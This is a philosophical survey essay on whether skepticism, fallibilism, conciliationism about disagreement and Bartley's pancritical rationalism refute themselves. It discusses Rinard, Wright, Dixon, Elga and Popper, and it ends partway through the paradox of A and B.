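In Rinard's next version of the story, the brain's creators can keep it going for only one minute, so they give it false memories of a normal life. Each step of the first argument now has a counterpart about the past. Ann's evidence about the past is limited to what she seems to remember, and she would seem to remember the same things if she had existed for less than a minute. It would be arbitrary for a skeptic to accept the first argument and reject the second.

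Doubt about the past leads to doubt about complex reasoning, by which Rinard means reasoning with more steps than a person can hold in mind at once. Most mathematical proofs and most interesting philosophical arguments are complex in this sense. When people reach the end of one, they have only an apparent memory of having argued for the conclusion. In her example, Candace works correctly through a long argument, loses track of the steps, and then learns that she has taken a drug that often causes false memories. She should stop believing the conclusion, even though her argument was good. If skepticism about the past is right, everyone should stop believing the conclusions of complex arguments for the same reason: they can't trust their memory of having argued for them.

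Some philosophers would say Candace's belief is still justified because she reached it by a reliable process. An external world skeptic cannot say this, because anyone with reliable eyes would then have justified beliefs about the external world.

The argument for doubting complex reasoning is itself complex, since it moves from the brain-in-a-vat scenario to doubts about the past and then to doubts about memory. Someone who accepts its conclusion can tell that they do not have the whole argument in mind. Either they believe the conclusion because of a complex argument, which in their own view justifies nothing, or they believe it without any argument, which would be irrational for such a surprising claim. Either way, they believe something that they think they should not believe.

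Rinard holds that this combination is never rational. She compares it to the case of Randall, who is sure his evidence does not justify believing that the stock market will return 8% a year. He believes it anyway and invests his savings. Her principle has critics, and she claims only that a skeptic has no special reason to reject it.

Rinard's argument does not show that skepticism is false, and she does not try to say which of the skeptic's premises is mistaken. Her argument also depends on the limits of human working memory. Someone with a much larger working memory could take in the whole case for skepticism at once and accept it without conflict. Rinard considers the objection that the rest of us should defer to such a person, and replies that deferring would itself rest on complex reasoning, so the conflict would return. This seems right, but it means that her argument is about what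 people like us can rationally believe, not about whether the skeptic's premises support the conclusion.

### Can the skeptic suspend judgement instead?

A skeptic who accepts all this might stop believing skepticism and suspend judgement about it. Rinard argues that this is irrational too. Suppose the former skeptic believes that rationality requires suspending judgement. They reached this belief by complex reasoning, and they are now suspending judgement about whether complex reasoning justifies anything. So they hold a belief that they do not consider rational.

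They could suspend judgement about that as well. But then they take an attitude without believing it to be rational, and Rinard thinks that if the simplest theory forbids this for belief, it would forbid it for every attitude. She adds that such people no longer have any idea why they are so unsure, so if they see their hands and feel inclined to believe the hands exist, they have no reason to resist. She also argues that rationality cannot forbid every attitude at once, since an ideal that did so could not guide anyone. Disbelief is the only attitude left, so rationality requires people to believe that external world skepticism is false.

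Satta (2023), in *Reasoning One's Way Back into Skepticism*, offers skeptics three ways to resist Rinard's argument. One is to deny knowledge but not justification. Many skeptics are infallibilists who think ordinary beliefs are well supported but fall short of the very high standard for knowledge. They can reject the words "nor has justification" in line 4. They then doubt only that we have knowledge of the past, and can still rely on memory and long arguments. This reply works, so Rinard's argument does not apply to such skeptics. However, they agree with fallibilists about how well supported people's beliefs are, and disagree mainly about whether to call any of them knowledge.

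Skeptics can also say that they value rationality only as a means to true beliefs. Rinard gives no evidence that skepticism is false, or that following her principles makes people's beliefs more accurate. Satta concludes that such skeptics may go on believing what their evidence seems to support. To show that this does not excuse every irrational belief, Satta imagines Randall, who relies on a financial model he does not understand. Randall cannot use the skeptic's defence, because he has good reason to think he has misread his evidence. But a skeptic who thinks that complex reasoning justifies nothing is closer to Randall than Satta allows. They used complex reasoning to work out what their evidence supports, so by their own view they are not justified in thinking they got it right.

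Satta also suggests that suspending judgement is the default. People suspend judgement when they lack good enough reasons to believe or disbelieve something, and they make no claim about how the world is, so it would be a mistake to demand everything of suspension that we demand of belief. Satta adds that it also seems irrational to disbelieve something when one's evidence does not support disbelief, as Rinard asks the skeptic to do. People who suspend judgement still remember why they are unsure and can go through the arguments again, though they no longer claim to know that the arguments are sound.

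This is the best of the three replies. Simplicity is a weak reason for requiring people to reject a view when they can find no fault in the argument for it. Rinard also says that a rational person would recognise the circumstances that call for suspending judgement. But "I don't have good enough reasons either way" is a short thought, and a person may be able to see that it is true without complex reasoning.

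The steps from skepticism about the external world to skepticism about the past, and from there to skepticism about complex reasoning, therefore work against a skeptic who denies justification as well as knowledge and accepts Rinard's principles. Such a skeptic cannot rationally believe skepticism on the basis of the usual argument. But the further step, that they must believe skepticism is false, fails. Someone who suspends judgement about skepticism, and about whether they ought to suspend it, is much like the Pyrrhonists, who said only that their arguments seemed persuasive for the moment.

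### Wright's argument about dreaming

In *Scepticism and Dreaming*, Wright (1991) had already tried to find a contradiction in the skeptic's premises. He treated skeptical arguments as paradoxes, in which apparently good reasoning leads from plausible premises to an unacceptable conclusion. Defeating an opponent in debate does not solve a paradox. If someone concludes that there is no reason to believe anything, and cannot find the mistake, learning that the conclusion defeats itself "simply intensifies the embarrassment". By this standard, Rinard's argument is incomplete because she does not say where the mistake is.

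Wright also thought that people could live without knowledge as long as their beliefs were justified. So he stated the skeptic's argument in terms of what he called warrant. A person has warrant for a belief when they have sufficient reason for it, and when learning how they formed it would not make their believing it worthless as evidence that it is true. Someone who dreams vividly that it is raining may reasonably believe that it is, but they have no warrant for the belief, even if it is raining.

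Let *p* be something Ann could learn now only by perceiving it. Let W*p* mean "a warrant to believe *p* is available to Ann now", and let D mean "Ann is dreaming".

1. ¬W(¬D). No test can give Ann a warrant for believing that she is awake. Pinching herself, for example, would help only if she already had a warrant for believing that she had really done it and not dreamed it.
2. W(W*p* → ¬D). Dreaming excludes perceiving, and Ann can work this out by reflection.
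3. Suppose that W*p*. Then WW*p*, on the assumption that anyone who has a warrant available can also get a warrant for believing that they do.
4. From lines 2 and 3, W(¬D), since warrant extends to whatever follows from warranted beliefs.
5. Line 4 contradicts line 1. So ¬W*p*, and perception never gives Ann a warrant for anything that she could not learn in another way.

Wright ran the same argument against reasoning. He first tried it with dreaming, but withdrew this version because a person may be able to reason well in a dream. He then defined a worse state, "maundering", which feels completely normal but excludes both perception and competent reasoning. Such a state is not absurd, since a hypnotised person might rehearse a proof line by line with complete conviction and not follow it at all.

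Let M mean "Ann is maundering", and let *q* be anything that she could learn only by reasoning. The premises ¬W(¬M) and W(W*q* → ¬M) have the same kind of support as lines 1 and 2, and the same steps lead to ¬W*q*. But Ann could learn "W*q* → ¬M" only by reasoning, so the conclusion implies that she has no warrant for it either. This contradicts the second premise, so the two premises about maundering cannot both be true. Wright infers that the matching support for the two premises about dreaming cannot have established them either.

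Wright suspected that the mistake was in line 1. Perhaps people have a warrant for believing that they are awake without having earned it by any test, an idea he found in Wittgenstein's last notes. But he said he had not shown that anyone has such a warrant. He claimed only that the principles the skeptic needs make it impossible to justify the skeptic's premises together.

Tymoczko and Vogel (1992), in *The Exorcist's Nightmare*, replied that a contradiction would not trouble someone who doubts reason. Such a skeptic borrows premises from people who trust reason and is happy to see them contradict themselves. They also argued that the fault may lie in Wright's rules for warrant. Let G be the sentence "I do not have warrant for this statement." If Ann has a warrant for G, then by the rule in line 3 she has a warrant for believing that she has one. But G means that she has none, so she also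 has a warrant for believing that she has none. She cannot have both warrants, so she has no warrant for G. But this conclusion is G, so she has proved G and does have a warrant for it. The rules therefore lead to a contradiction without any mention of dreaming or maundering.

O'Hara argues in *Sceptical Overkill* that a skeptic can make the maundering premises consistent by applying the second only to people who are not maundering. But the premises then imply that everybody is maundering all the time. O'Hara acknowledges that this is a problem for the skeptic too, because if competent reasoning is impossible, nobody can have arrived at skepticism by reasoning competently.

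Tymoczko and Vogel's most damaging objection is that the skeptic can use a simpler argument. If Berlioz was French, then John Major is not falsely dreaming that Berlioz was French. He has no warrant for believing that he is not falsely dreaming this. So he has no warrant for believing that Berlioz was French. This argument does not use the rule in line 3, and a contradiction in the maundering argument need not affect it.

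### A dilemma for the argument from closure

The Berlioz argument has the same form as the most common modern argument for external world skepticism, which Dixon (2022), in *The insignificance of philosophical skepticism*, states in terms of knowledge:

1. If Ann knows that she has hands, she knows that she is not a handless brain in a vat.
2. Ann does not know that she is not a handless brain in a vat.
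3. So Ann does not know that she has hands.

Dixon asks whether Ann could know line 3. If she did, she could deduce that she fails to meet the conditions for knowing that she has hands, and by closure she would know this conclusion. But suppose her brain is incompatible with the simulation, so that any simulated object would appear to her labeled "simulated" in big red letters. She could then tell real hands from simulated ones by looking, and so would meet the conditions. Her experience does not rule this out, just as it does not rule out the vat. So by the skeptic's own standard, she does not know that she fails to meet the conditions, and therefore does not know line 3.

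This puts the skeptic in a dilemma. If Ann knows lines 1 and 2, then by closure she knows line 3, which contradicts the result that she does not know it. If she does not know both lines, Dixon considers the argument "idle", meaning that it gives no support to skepticism.

A skeptic can answer that the premises are justified even though nobody knows them. Dixon replies that a deductive argument justifies its conclusion only if it would, in some possible situation, put someone in a position to know that conclusion. The skeptic's reasoning rules out any such situation.

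This principle seems too strong. Suppose a lottery company holds a draw with millions of tickets and burns all the records before anyone looks at the result. A ticket-holder seems to have excellent justification for believing both "my ticket lost" and "nobody will ever know that my ticket lost". They can deduce the conjunction of the two, but by Fitch's reasoning nobody could know it. So a deductive argument can justify a conclusion that nobody could know, unless even enormous odds fail to justify believing that the ticket lost. The dilemma therefore works against skeptics who claim to know their premises, but not against those who claim only that their premises are justified.

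Dixon also concedes that the closure argument succeeds if it is meant only to show that our ordinary commitments about knowledge conflict and need revising. A skeptic who argues from other people's premises does not need to show more than this.

### What a weaker thesis must avoid

Wright and Rinard both raise versions of the instability objection. In the September 2026 review, Salow counts it among the main challenges to skepticism "as a positive position" and regrets that Kvanvig, who develops a theory of knowledge on the skeptic's behalf, does not discuss it. Salow gives the example of a person whose deduction and memory are perfect but who is not sure that they are. This person's long deductions never go wrong, yet it is tempting to say that the person does not know the conclusions.

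The word "positive" matters because the challenge is serious for someone who accepts skepticism because of an argument, but much less serious for someone who suspends judgement or only points out conflicts in what others believe.

Fallibilists also argue for a positive position, so they could face the same charge. To escape it, they need a thesis that doesn't discredit the premises they use to support it. For example, a fallibilist who argues from people's past mistakes relies on memory and on having identified those mistakes correctly, and fallibilism implies that these premises may be false. This does no harm if a premise that may be false can still be a good reason for a conclusion. But if the possibility of error made a premise unfit to rely on, the fallibilist's argument would undermine itself just as the skeptic's does.

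## Does "all knowledge is tentative" refute itself?

The five-line proof that nobody can know universal skepticism to be true fails against fallibilism. Suppose Ann knows that any belief, however well supported, may be false. Only truths can be known, so fallibilism is true, and her belief in it may itself be false. This is not a contradiction, because "this may be false" does not imply "this is false".

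A small example shows that fallibilism can apply to itself and still be true. Suppose Ann has just three beliefs:

1. The library closes at six. She read this on a sign.
2. Her brother was born on a Tuesday. She remembers her mother telling her so.
3. Every belief of hers comes from a method that sometimes produces false beliefs. She concluded this after years of noticing her own mistakes.

Suppose also that each of the three methods goes wrong 5% of the time, but that none of them did on this occasion. The third belief is a small-scale version of fallibilism. It is true, because all three methods sometimes err, and it applies to itself. This example contains no contradiction, so fallibilism cannot be false merely because it applies to itself.

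Given the error rates, the third belief must be true. It is still fallible, because Ann has no independent way to know those rates. Her way of judging her own reliability goes wrong one time in twenty, and it could have led her to believe that her memory never fails.

### Is it certain that nothing is certain?

Critics often put the objection as a dilemma about certainty. They ask a fallibilist who says "nothing is certain" whether that is certain.

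If the fallibilist says that "all knowledge is tentative" is itself certain, then something is certain and the claim is false. Changing the claim to "nothing is certain except this" has the same drawbacks as the exemption that Antipater offered the Academics.

If the fallibilist says it is not certain that nothing is certain, the critic replies that perhaps something is certain after all. The fallibilist has to agree, in the sense that nobody can be certain otherwise, but this is compatible with nothing's being certain. The fallibilist's answer follows from the thesis, since if nothing is certain, then neither is the claim that nothing is. The critic can then ask whether that answer is itself certain, and the fallibilist can answer "no" however many times the question is repeated.

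A fallibilist who answers no cannot dismiss every supposed certainty in advance, and has to look at the candidates. The best known is Descartes' "I exist". Descartes argued that even a demon with the power to plant false beliefs in him could not deceive him about this, because there has to be someone to deceive. The eighteenth-century writer Georg Lichtenberg objected that Descartes was entitled only to "there is some thinking occurring". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fallibilism, almost all philosophers of knowledge agree that few other beliefs, if any, could be certain in this way even if Descartes was right. If he was right, "I exist" is a counterexample that makes universal fallibilism false without showing that it refutes itself, and a fallibilist has to settle for a restricted version.

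Peirce wrote that we can never be absolutely sure of anything. He thought reasoning could not give us absolute certainty, exactitude or universality, and that if reasoning could not, neither could experience, intuition or revelation. His doctrine seems to apply to itself. In a draft treatise of 1902, he remarked that if he had to make an exception, it would be for the assertion that every assertion but this one is fallible. The "if" makes this read more like a concession to a persistent critic than a considered exemption. He added that many other propositions are infallible for practical purposes.

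Some of Peirce's readers think he needed his metaphysics to hold such a sweeping view. *Charles S. Peirce's Universal Fallibilism* argues that universal fallibilism is consistent only if we think of knowledge as evolving. Peirce believed that everything in nature evolves and becomes more orderly, so that knowledge always contains some indeterminacy, but less and less of it. *The Importance of Being Earnest* likewise says that Peirce needs his metaphysics to keep his fallibilism free of skepticism, and that no other fallibilist now seems willing to accept that metaphysics.

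Ann's three beliefs suggest that consistency requires much less than this, since her case doesn't depend on an evolving universe. Peirce's metaphysics may still help explain why inquiry should become more reliable in the long run, but a fallibilist who wants only to answer the charge of self-refutation doesn't have to explain that.

### Truths that could not have been false

"May be false" is ambiguous, and fallibilism is false on one natural reading, that every belief could have been false. Australia has more than a thousand kangaroos, but it might have had none, so the belief that it has more than a thousand could have been false. The belief that 2 + 2 = 4 could not have been false, so it is a counterexample to fallibilism on this reading.

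On this reading the thesis would also face a problem when applied to itself. Let F be the claim "everything that anyone believes could have been false". Philosophers who argue for fallibilism from the nature of evidence or of finite minds seem to think that fallibilism holds necessarily. But if F holds necessarily and somebody believes it, then that person believes something that could not have been false, which makes F false. So F cannot be a necessary truth that anyone believes.

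Fallibilism concerns people's grounds for belief, so the Internet Encyclopedia repairs the definition by looking at how people form beliefs. It counts a belief as fallible if the person's justification for it is an instance of a more general way of thinking that can lead to false beliefs, even if this particular belief could not be false. Even a mathematician's belief that 2 + 2 = 4, based on a proof, is fallible in this sense, because people make mistakes in proofs. Peirce similarly pointed out that a person could slip when multiplying two by two, and that because people have done this multiplication only a finite number of times, they could have made the same slip every time. He also said that it would be great folly to take this doubt seriously.

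The repaired definition applies easily to fallibilism. People come to believe it through philosophical argument, which has produced many false beliefs. Even if fallibilism is a necessary truth, they reached it by a method that could have led them to a false belief.

The repair's weak point is that it does not settle how broadly to describe a method. Ann's method sometimes fails if it is described as "doing sums in her head", but never if it is described as "concluding that 2 + 2 = 4". The narrowest descriptions make every belief in a necessary truth infallible, while the broadest ("thinking about things") make every belief fallible, including "I exist". A fallibilist needs some principled description in between, such as the procedure a person would also have used on similar questions. Theories that define knowledge by the reliability of methods have the same problem, and there is no agreed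 solution.

Stephen Hetherington and Baron Reed have proposed a different repair, on which a person knows something fallibly if their belief could have failed to be knowledge, whether because it could have been false or for some other reason. Leite is not fully satisfied with this. When philosophers call mathematical knowledge fallible, they mean that there is a gap between a person's justification and the truth of what they believe, and Leite writes that nobody has fully explained what that gap would be when the truth is a necessary one. The missing explanation leaves fallibilism unclear on this point but does not make it self-refuting.

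### What the logic of certainty requires

Logicians usually study certainty with the tools they developed for necessity, and some of the standard rules contradict fallibilism directly. Write C*p* for "Ann is certain that *p*". A fallibilist who thinks that nobody is entitled to be certain of anything will say that if Ann is reasonable, there is no *p* such that C*p*. Call this universal uncertainty. Two rules conflict with it:

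- *Necessitation.* If *p* is a theorem, then C*p*.
- *Negative introspection.* If ¬C*p*, then C¬C*p*.

All the standard systems include necessitation, the rule that Ann is certain of every theorem. "Either it is raining or it is not" is a theorem, so by this rule Ann is certain of it, and universal uncertainty is false.

Only some systems include negative introspection, the rule that anyone who is not certain of a claim is certain that they are not certain of it. Under this rule, Ann must be certain of something, because for any claim, she is either certain of it or certain that she is not certain of it.

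Negative introspection also makes the dilemma about certainty much harder for the fallibilist. A fallibilist who answers "no" has to allow that some claim *p* may be certain after all (¬C¬C*p*). The contrapositive of negative introspection is that if ¬C¬C*p*, then C*p*. So for anyone who accepts the rule, "perhaps this is certain" implies "this is certain", and the fallibilist's otherwise harmless concession contradicts the claim that nothing is certain.

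A fallibilist therefore has to reject both rules as accounts of reasonable certainty, but can keep most of the others. Logicians commonly assume that what is certain is true, that anyone who is certain of something is certain that they are, and that anyone who is certain of some premises, and certain that a conclusion follows from them, is certain of the conclusion. These principles apply only to someone who is already certain of something, so they hold trivially if no one is. The fallibilist has to give up only the rules that produce certainty where there was none before.

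It is also not hard to build a formal system without certainties. In 1965 Saul Kripke described models for some older and weaker logics of necessity that contain situations where nothing is necessary and everything is possible. If we read "necessary" as "certain", nothing is certain in these situations, yet the ordinary laws for "and", "or" and "not" still hold.

There are good reasons to reject both rules anyway. Necessitation makes Ann certain of every theorem, including those with proofs too long for anyone to read. Logicians defend it as a description of an ideal reasoner who never makes a mistake in logic. But Candace reasoned correctly, and she still ought to have doubted her conclusion once she learned that she had taken a drug that causes false memories. The case against negative introspection is that people are often wrong about how sure they are, and many have never considered the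 matter.

Under fallibilism, the theorems remain true and everyone can go on using them, but the usual picture of an ideally rational person, who is certain of all of logic, no longer describes what a rational person should be like. A fallibilist can say that the thesis applies only to beings who sometimes make mistakes, in which case the picture still describes beings who never do. Or they can say that even a flawless reasoner could not be certain of being flawless, in which case they need a different picture of ideal rationality. The same choice arises for standard probability theory, which gives every logical truth a probability of 1.

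### "Each may be false" and "some are false"

Fallibilists sometimes slide from "each of my beliefs may be false" to "at least one of my beliefs is false". The second claim is different and leads to a well-known puzzle.

*The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) begins with the acknowledgements in academic books. The mathematician R. L. Wilder, for example, thanked his colleagues in a preface and took responsibility for "the errors and shortcomings to be found herein". Makinson imagines an author who believes every statement in a new book. Readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books, so the author also believes that at least one statement in this one is false. The author seems entirely reasonable, yet can see that these beliefs cannot all be true.

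Suppose the book makes 1,000 independent claims and each has a 99.9% chance of being true. The chance that all of them are true is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. So the author should be almost sure of each claim and also think there is about a 63% chance that the book contains a mistake. With fewer than 693 such claims, the book would probably have no mistakes. If each claim has only a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is about 86% for three claims but just under half for fourteen.

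Fallibilism is the view that each claim may be false, which is as true of a leaflet with three claims as it is of the long book. This differs from the view that at least one claim is false, which is likely for the book but unlikely for the leaflet. Fallibilism is therefore true even of people who have never made a mistake, provided that they could have.

Philosophers disagree about what the author should believe:

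- Makinson tentatively suggested that each of the author's beliefs is rational but that the whole set is not. He admitted that this has an unwelcome consequence, since the author would then have to change some of them.
- Williams (2018), in *Once you think you're wrong, you must be right*, argues that rationality can require a person to have inconsistent beliefs and to know it. Someone who believes both a claim and its negation is bound to be wrong about half of that pair, whereas someone in a position like the author's may be wrong about only one thing in a thousand. Giving up all the beliefs to avoid one unidentified mistake would be a bad bargain.
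- Lissia and Sprenger restrict the rule that a person who rationally believes several things may also believe them all together. They add that the puzzle comes back in another form unless we also restrict the rule that takes us from "*p*" and "if *p* then *q*" to "*q*".
- Clarke, in *Preface Writers Are Consistent*, denies that the author has inconsistent beliefs in the first place.

A fallibilist can accept any of these. The puzzle does not come from fallibilism, since everyone with thousands of beliefs, fallibilist or not, has excellent evidence that some of them are false.

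The preface sentence becomes stranger if it also applies to itself. Let M be Ann's belief "at least one of my beliefs, including this one, is false". If any of her other beliefs is false, M is true and no difficulty arises. But suppose all the others are true.

1. If M is true, then one of Ann's beliefs is false. It is not one of the others, so it is M.
2. If M is false, then none of Ann's beliefs is false. So M is true.

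M is then true if and only if it is false, like the liar's sentence "this sentence is false". Williams, who credits the point to Doris Olin, concludes that Ann's other beliefs cannot all have been true, since no belief can be both true and false, and that anyone who believes M is therefore right.

This argument proves too much. Suppose Ann's only other belief is that snow is white. If she also adopted M, she could prove that snow is not white. It is much more plausible that in this case M is neither true nor false, or fails to express anything. Williams considers this reply and objects that Ann could surely believe M, since it seems to express a clear thought. But the liar's sentence also seems to express a clear thought at first. Williams is more confident about a version that excludes itself ("at least one of my *other* beliefs is false"), which covers nearly everything a modest person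 wants to say and is not paradoxical.

Fallibilism can apply to itself. Ann can believe "each of my beliefs, including this one, may be false." If all her other beliefs are true, this one is also true, and it does not imply that any of them is false.

### What past mistakes can show

The usual argument for fallibilism starts from past mistakes. People have misjudged evidence, misremembered events, believed that a straight stick in water was bent, and reasoned badly, often without feeling that anything was wrong. The fallibilist concludes that any belief may be false, however right it feels. A critic can object that, by the fallibilist's own account, these may not have been mistakes.

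The argument withstands this objection unusually well. Suppose Ann believes that whales are not fish and remembers believing as a child that they were.

1. If her memory is right, she has believed both that whales are fish and that they are not. One of those beliefs is false.
2. If her memory is wrong, then her present belief about what she thought as a child is false.
3. Either way, Ann has had at least one false belief.

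She does not have to know which belief it was, or anything about whales. The same holds on a larger scale. Suppose a historian of science lists forty past errors but is mistaken about two of them, because the old theories were right after all. The list then contains thirty-eight genuine errors, and the historian's own two mistakes bring the total back to forty. If a critic is right that an example was not an error, the historian's mistake about it is an example instead. The fallibilist therefore needs only fallible knowledge here, and is in a better position than the skeptic in Rinard's argument, whose conclusion removed the reasons for accepting it.

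This shows that people make mistakes, but universal fallibilism makes the further claim that every method of forming beliefs can fail. That step is an ampliative inference, which fallibilists themselves say can go wrong. Past errors in eyesight and astronomy are good evidence that those methods are fallible, but weaker evidence that we could be wrong about "2 + 2 = 4", which hardly anybody has got wrong, and weaker still about "I exist". The Internet Encyclopedia says that whether people are fallible enough to support the universal thesis is partly an empirical question, and notes that those who study it have the same failings.

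Descartes' demon supports a more general argument. If a being could plant any belief in a person, along with all the evidence for it, then any belief could be false, even if nobody has ever made a mistake. But this argument depends on the premise that such deception is possible for every belief, and Descartes thought "I exist" was an exception. So the evidence for fallibilism is very strong for most beliefs and weaker for a few simple ones. A fallibilist can accept this, because the thesis doesn't require the case for it to be conclusive.

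Past scientific mistakes would be a poor basis for concluding that most of what scientists now believe is false. Scientists and historians identify past errors by comparing old theories with present ones, so if most present beliefs are false, many of these comparisons are worthless. By the reasoning above, there would still be plenty of errors somewhere, but nobody could say how many there were or which methods were to blame. This conclusion would therefore undermine itself more than the weaker claim that any present belief may be false does.

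### A rule that may advise against itself

Fallibilism implies that it may itself be false, but because it is a claim and not a rule, it doesn't require anyone to do anything about that. Rules for changing one's mind are more vulnerable to self-refutation. The most discussed example is the conciliatory view of disagreement, which holds that a person should move towards the opinion of equally competent people who disagree with them. Suppose two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads, without distraction, and get different answers. It seems that both should become much less confident in their answers.

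Equally competent philosophers disagree about the conciliatory view itself, so anyone who holds it should apparently become less confident of it. Brian Weatherson was among the first to raise this objection.

Adam Elga gave the best-known treatment in a chapter of Feldman and Warfield's *Disagreement* (2010). He first answers a weaker objection, that conciliatory people will end up conceding everything to stubborn ones. Suppose Ann thinks it will rain and her stubborn friend thinks it won't. She moves toward his view, but he doesn't move toward hers. They still disagree, so she moves again. Elga replies that she should move only once. She already knew her friend was stubborn, so she learns nothing new when he repeats himself.

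The objection about disagreement over disagreement is another matter, and Elga accepts it. He compares a rule for forming beliefs to a magazine that rates household goods, an analogy he adapts from David Lewis. Suppose that *Consumer Reports* also rates consumer magazines:

1. *Consumer Reports* recommends buying only toaster X.
2. *Smart Shopper* recommends buying only toaster Y.
3. *Consumer Reports* recommends following *Smart Shopper*.

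A reader cannot follow all the advice in *Consumer Reports* if it recommends one toaster and also recommends following another magazine that recommends a different one. Similarly, suppose a person's basic method for responding to evidence requires belief X after seeing lightning and then a rainbow, but also requires switching, on seeing lightning, to a method that requires belief Y after the same two events. If nobody can believe both X and Y, nobody can follow the basic method. Elga concludes that a conciliatory view with no exceptions is incoherent.

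Elga's solution is to exempt the view from itself. People should revise their opinions when others disagree with them about the weather or politics, but not when the disagreement is about how to respond to disagreement. Elga answers the charge of special pleading by imagining a reader who complains that *Consumer Reports* always ranks itself first. The editors can reply that they have no choice, because recommending a toaster means presenting the recommendation as a good one, and they cannot do that while ranking contrary advice above it. Elga thinks the same holds for any fundamental rule, meaning one that no other rule governs, so the reason for the exemption is not specific to disagreement.

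He also considers two views that avoid the problem without an exemption. On the first, nobody needs to change their mind because of a disagreement. On the second, each person should believe whatever the original evidence in fact supported, so the friend who added up the bill correctly should keep their answer and the other should change theirs. Elga argues that the problem gives us no reason to prefer these views, because the exemption is not arbitrary.

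Few of his colleagues were satisfied with the exemption. Blessenohl, in *Self-Exempting Conciliationism is Arbitrary*, argues that it remains arbitrary. He also rejects John Pittard's defence, which holds that the concern to defer to others supports moving towards their view in ordinary disagreements but not in disagreements about how to respond to disagreement. Matheson (2015), in *Epistemic Norms and Self-Defeat*, instead weakens the rule so that a disagreement counts against a belief but further evidence can cancel its effect. The weaker rule need not lead to conflicting instructions.

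Dixon's *No Hope for Conciliationism* reaches the most pessimistic verdict. Dixon separates the charge that the rule gives inconsistent advice from a simpler one. If competent people who disagree should suspend judgement, they should suspend judgement about this rule, because competent people disagree about it. Any defence of the rule will rely on premises that other competent philosophers reject, as the replies to Elga show, so by the same rule its supporters should suspend judgement about the defence too. Dixon concludes that the problem is almost certainly permanent and that people should abandon conciliationism.

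Dixon's argument shows that supporters of the conciliatory rule cannot justifiably believe it while the disagreement over it lasts, but he agrees that it does not show the rule to be false. If everyone came to accept the rule for good reasons, the problem would disappear. In the terms used for skepticism, the conciliatory view is self-undermining, and only because of how opinion happens to be divided. Pointing out that competent philosophers also disagree with Dixon, as Justin (2025) does explicitly in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, does not answer him, because he borrows the conciliatory premise from his opponents, much as Arcesilaus borrowed from the Stoics, and need not accept it himself.

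Justin separates what is special about disagreement from the more general question of whether evidence that a person may have reasoned badly should affect their beliefs about the original subject. He thinks this question is still open, but that if the answer is yes, the conciliatory view probably follows. Gausselin (2024), in *Conciliationism and the Peer-undermining Problem*, presents a new problem with a similar structure and argues that most existing solutions do not solve it. So the conciliatory view has no settled defence, with or without Elga's exemption.

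Elga's general lesson is that a fundamental rule must be "dogmatic with respect to its own correctness". If that were right, nobody could consistently be a fallibilist about everything. But his argument supports something weaker. The editors of *Consumer Reports* cannot recommend a rival magazine, but they can print a notice that about one in twenty of their ratings turns out to be wrong and that their rating of magazines may be among them. Readers can believe the notice and still buy toaster X.

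Elga does consider people who lose only part of their confidence in a rule. He argues that they too will start to respond differently to later disagreements, and so will in effect have switched to a competing method. This is a problem for someone whose doubts grow each time they meet an opponent, but not for someone who has always been 95% sure of a rule and has always followed it, because their doubt never changes what they do. Fallibilists can therefore admit that their most basic rule for weighing evidence may be mistaken, but they cannot coherently adopt a basic rule that would require them, given some possible evidence, to weigh that same evidence by a different rule.

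## Can everything be open to criticism, including this claim and the rules of argument?

A person can admit that any of their beliefs may be false and still refuse to discuss them. The philosopher of science Karl Popper wanted people to go further and keep every belief open to criticism. He and his followers argued for decades about whether this recommendation could be open to criticism too.

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper criticized an older kind of rationalism, whose principle is that people should discard any assumption they cannot support by argument or experience. Cíntora (2024), in *Pancritical Rationalism Re Examined*, gives the example of the Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford, who wrote that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. Popper objected that people who follow the principle should discard the principle itself, because they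 cannot support it by argument or experience. Arguments impress only people who already take arguments seriously, so anyone who argues for the principle relies on the attitude they want to support.

This makes the principle self-undermining without showing that it is wrong. The objection also assumes that circular support is no support. Someone could reply that reasoning has worked well so far, which is some reason to keep using it. But that reply is itself reasoning, so it will not persuade anyone who has given up reasoning.

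Popper concluded that anyone who adopts the rationalist attitude does so out of "an irrational faith in reason". He defended the choice on moral grounds, because he thought that people who rely on passion instead of argument end up settling disputes by force. Lam (2007) writes in *A Justification For Popper's Non-Justificationism* that Popper traced his view back to a young Nazi who told him "I don't argue: I shoot!" shortly before Hitler came to power.

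William Warren Bartley, a former student of Popper's, thought this admission conceded too much. If everybody has to take something on faith, a religious believer or a fanatic can choose any faith, and can reply to a rationalist who complains, "You have done the same thing." Bartley called this retort the *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too".

Even if everyone must take something on faith, the retort does not show that people may take anything on faith. Some commitments can still be wiser than others, and Popper's rationalist makes only one and gives a moral reason for it. But the retort does work against rationalists who criticise other people's commitments purely for lacking support, since by Popper's own account theirs lacks support too.

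### Justify nothing, criticise everything

Watkins (1969), in *Comprehensively Critical Rationalism*, describes Bartley's question in *The Retreat to Commitment* (1962) as whether people can hold rationalism in a way that meets its own requirements. Bartley answered that they can if rationality does not require justification. On his view, a person may rationally hold a position without support, provided that they keep it open to criticism and it has survived serious criticism so far. Critics can test it against experience, compare it with rival theories, check it for consistency, or ask whether it solves the problem it was meant to solve. Bartley called this view comprehensively critical rationalism, and later pancritical rationalism.

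The change matters because a chain of support has to start with something unsupported, while criticism has no such starting point. When Ann criticises one belief, she takes others for granted, but she can criticise those later. So the fanatic is wrong to say that she, too, protects some belief from criticism.

Popper accepted part of this. Taliga (2026) notes in *On Comprehensively Critical Rationalism, Relativism, and Fake Criticism* that Popper changed the passage about irrational faith in later editions to refer to an "at least tentative" act of faith. But in 1992 he insisted that critical rationalism was an attitude, not a theory, and that Bartley's theory therefore could not replace it. Diller (2015) goes further in *Pancritical rationalism* and argues that Bartley misread Popper, who had written in 1945 that people can in principle criticise any assumption. Diller also considers the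 moral decision one of the best features of Popper's view, because it takes some effort every day not to dismiss irritating arguments.

### The paradox of A and B

Bartley himself published the best-known objection to his view, which he had drawn from the philosopher John Post. It concerns two claims:

(A) All positions are open to criticism.

(B) A is open to criticism.

Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

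1. A implies B.
2. So if B is false, A is false.
3. So anyone who shows that B is false can also show that A is false.
4. Anyone who shows that A is false has criticised A, and has thereby shown that A is open to criticism. That is B.
5. So anyone who shows that B is false has also shown that B is true, which is impossible.
6. So B is not open to criticism. But B is a position, so A is false.

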